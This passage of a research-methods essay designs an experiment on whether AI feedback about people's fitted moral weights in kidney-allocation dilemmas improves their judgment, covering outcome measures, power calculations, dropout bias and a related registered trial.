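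The system should explain the weights without access to the interview, because otherwise it might detect that a stranger's model doesn't fit. This puts true feedback at a disadvantage, because it can't include examples from the person's own past, which can make a description more informative. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared their ratings of themselves with an AI system's ratings of their behaviour at work. Some changed their minds after seeing incidents they had forgotten or played down, and in 99 of 411 comparisons people looked for a middle ground between the two ratings. A follow-up experiment could add such examples to true feedback, but it could not add matching ones to feedback based on a stranger's model.

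The experiment should also test people after a delay. The shift in *Deflecting the Value Compass* had mostly disappeared by the next task, but the paper cites a 30-minute exercise that still had detectable effects on values four weeks later. The first test could come right after the activity, and the second four weeks later, without any AI.

The delay makes the deception more serious, because some people would believe something false about their values for a month. Chan and colleagues cite research in which false reports of people's views had especially lasting effects if people had explained the reported views as their own. So the system should not ask either feedback group to defend the weights. At the end, the researchers would reveal the deception, offer everyone their true weights and contact those who had dropped out. These safeguards may be enough for choices between imaginary patients,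 but researchers shouldn't give a false model to someone facing a real medical decision.

### What to measure, and what each measure misses

| Outcome | Improvement it tests | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy about one's own weights | Introspection | Compare the weights people report with those fitted to new choices | People may choose to fit what they believe about themselves |
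| Violations of axioms accepted beforehand | Coherence | Count how often new choices break those axioms | Someone who considers only one feature may break none |
| Resistance to irrelevant changes | Coherence | Repeat dilemmas with different wording or order | Prejudice can also resist rewording |
| Blind scoring of reasons | Moral judgment | Raters score written reasons without knowing the person's group | A good writer can defend a bad decision |
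| Transfer | Moral judgment | Give people dilemmas about another topic, such as social housing, without the AI | A bad principle transfers as easily as a good one |
| Endorsement after disclosure | Choices that serve a person's aims | Explain how the system worked, then ask which choices people stand by | People may defend a choice to avoid feeling fooled |

Introspective accuracy depends on when people report their weights. People who report last, as in Morris and colleagues' studies, can infer some of their weights from their choices, while people who report first may try to make choices that match their reports. Researchers could randomly vary the order. For the three groups that were interviewed, researchers could also compare people's reports with the choices they made before any feedback. Each person's correlation will be imprecise if there are only a few features, so the average size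 of the errors is a useful second measure.

Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives are the best axioms to test, because Bayle and colleagues found that people treat violations of these two as mistakes. Both are easy to apply to choices between patients. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, someone who would give a kidney to A when A, B and C need it should also choose A when only A and B do.

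Tests of rewording need a baseline too. If people reverse 15% of their answers when they see an identical dilemma again and 25% when the wording changes, only the extra 10 percentage points are due to the wording.

Blind scoring is difficult because the wording of an answer can reveal which group the person was in. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, people's advice retained words and ideas from their conversations with the chatbots. A human rater might recognise that phrasing, and an AI rater might reward it. Rewriting all the answers in the same plain style would help, but could remove real differences in the reasoning.

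Raters may also disagree. For *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians and colleagues had four language models sort people's explanations that one researcher had already sorted. The models' agreement with the researcher ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At least two human raters should therefore score every answer in the experiment, using criteria such as whether the person gets the facts right and answers the strongest objection.

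Asking people whether the process felt insightful is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Reflection Before Action* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and Hung, 2025) found that people thought their reflections were deeper and broader than the researchers' measures showed. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), people generally found invented predictions about themselves convincing, whether the supposed source was AI, astrology or a personality test.

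Even awareness of the problem may not protect people from it. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which discusses the same interviews as Yun and colleagues, reports that several of the people who revised their view of themselves noticed their automation bias as it happened.

Endorsement after disclosure is a stricter test because people then know whether the weights they saw were their own. It also allows for preferences formed during the experiment. Ana's sister might learn that the 90% figure was false and still decide to give light more weight than she used to.

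The reasons people give can help researchers interpret such answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a choice-blindness experiment in which 50 people compared AI-written texts. Some people who didn't report that their choice had been swapped still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Someone may likewise accept a stranger's weights while giving reasons that reflect her own earlier view, so researchers should examine people's written reasons as well as their choices.

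### How many people it would take

To compare the averages of two groups, the researchers need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the standardised difference they want to be able to detect. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d. Halving d quadruples the number of people:

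| Difference to detect (d) | People per group | All five groups | Recruits needed if 65% finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | 1,950 | 3,000 |
| 0.3 | about 174 | 870 | 1,340 |
| 0.4 | about 98 | 490 | 755 |

A difference of 0.2 is a sensible target, since values clarification reduced decisional conflict by about that much. Many existing studies could not reliably detect an effect that small. Tarvirdians and colleagues tested the counting chatbot with 64 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.5. *Deflecting the Value Compass* had 50 per group, enough to detect about 0.56 by this formula, although adjusting for people's earlier answers can make a study more sensitive.

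Adjusting for people's scores before the activity would help here too. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed, because it multiplies that number by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. But measuring people beforehand is itself a form of elicitation. Li and colleagues faced the same problem in their study of group discussions and asked only for people's initial view of the policy, so that other questions wouldn't prompt reflection. A similarly short baseline would be a reasonable compromise for the kidney experiment.

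Comparing every pair of groups on many outcomes would produce some false positives by chance, so the researchers should register one main comparison in advance, such as whether true feedback improves people's accuracy about their own weights more than another person's model does. With four main comparisons, a standard correction would lower the significance threshold for each from 5% to 1.25% and raise the sample needed to detect an effect of d = 0.2 to about 560 people per group.

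Unreliable scoring also increases the number of participants needed. If half of the variation in the scores for people's reasons comes from disagreement among raters, a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations will look like 0.28. The researchers would then need about 196 people per group instead of 98.

The 65% in the table is the share of the reflective group who finished BIT's experiment, compared with 94% of the group without AI. Recruiting more people can restore the sample size but can't remove the bias caused by uneven dropout. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and that half of all people are careful and score 6 on a test of reasoning while the other half are hasty and score 4. If everyone finishes, the average is 5. If 30% of the chatbot group drop out and all of them are hasty, the average of those left is 5.4. The chatbot would then appear to improve scores by about 0.45 standard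 deviations, which is larger than most of the real effects the experiment is designed to detect. Making the activities equally long and demanding, and paying people well to return, would reduce this risk.

Excluding inattentive people can cause a similar bias. In their third experiment, Chan and colleagues excluded 59 of their 450 recruits for failing to correctly report the description they had received or its source. A description probably has the least influence on people who forget it, so excluding them may exaggerate its effect. The main analysis should include everyone who gave final answers and keep each person in their assigned group.

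A smaller experiment could study only people who misjudge their own weights. Suppose a quarter of people do, and true feedback improves their accuracy by 0.8 standard deviations without affecting anyone else. The average effect is then 0.2 standard deviations, which takes 390 people per group to detect. If researchers first screen for the quarter who misjudge their weights, they need only about 25 people per group, which means screening about 100 for each group. These people's scores would improve partly through regression to the mean, but equally in all groups. But because screening requires elicitation, this experiment can't include a group that answers no questions.

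### The nearest registered trial

As of December 2026, no publicly registered trial appears to compare people's own fitted models with someone else's and then test their judgment. *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation* (Brooksby and Morozova, 2025) is the nearest match. It is listed in a registry of economics experiments and was scheduled to run from October to December 2025.

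Participants make choices that economists use to estimate attitudes to risk, patience or generosity. For example, they say how much a lottery ticket is worth to them or divide money with a stranger. Half of them have a chat window where they can consult a language model while they decide, and the other half don't. The study is designed to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, with 64 people planned per group for the risk tasks and 50 for the social ones. By the formula above, detecting that difference takes 63 people per group, so the groups for the social tasks are slightly too small.

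The trial tests whether access to AI changes the preferences that researchers measure. Brooksby and Morozova will fit models of participants' risk and time preferences, but they don't mention plans to show participants the results, test them later without AI or judge whether their choices improved. They will record how confident participants are in each choice and how much they would pay to have the AI revise their decisions.

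The chat is optional, which could hide an effect. If 40% of people use it and their answers shift by 0.5 standard deviations, the group average shifts by only 0.2. Brooksby and Morozova therefore plan to estimate both the effect of offering the chat and the effect on those who use it. According to the registry entry, last updated the day before the planned start, access made little difference to most outcomes, presumably in a pilot. Using the AI had more influence on tasks that people found unintuitive and on those where it could suggest a specific number. Fitted weights are also specific numbers and may influence people in the same way, which is another reason to include a group that sees the wrong weights.
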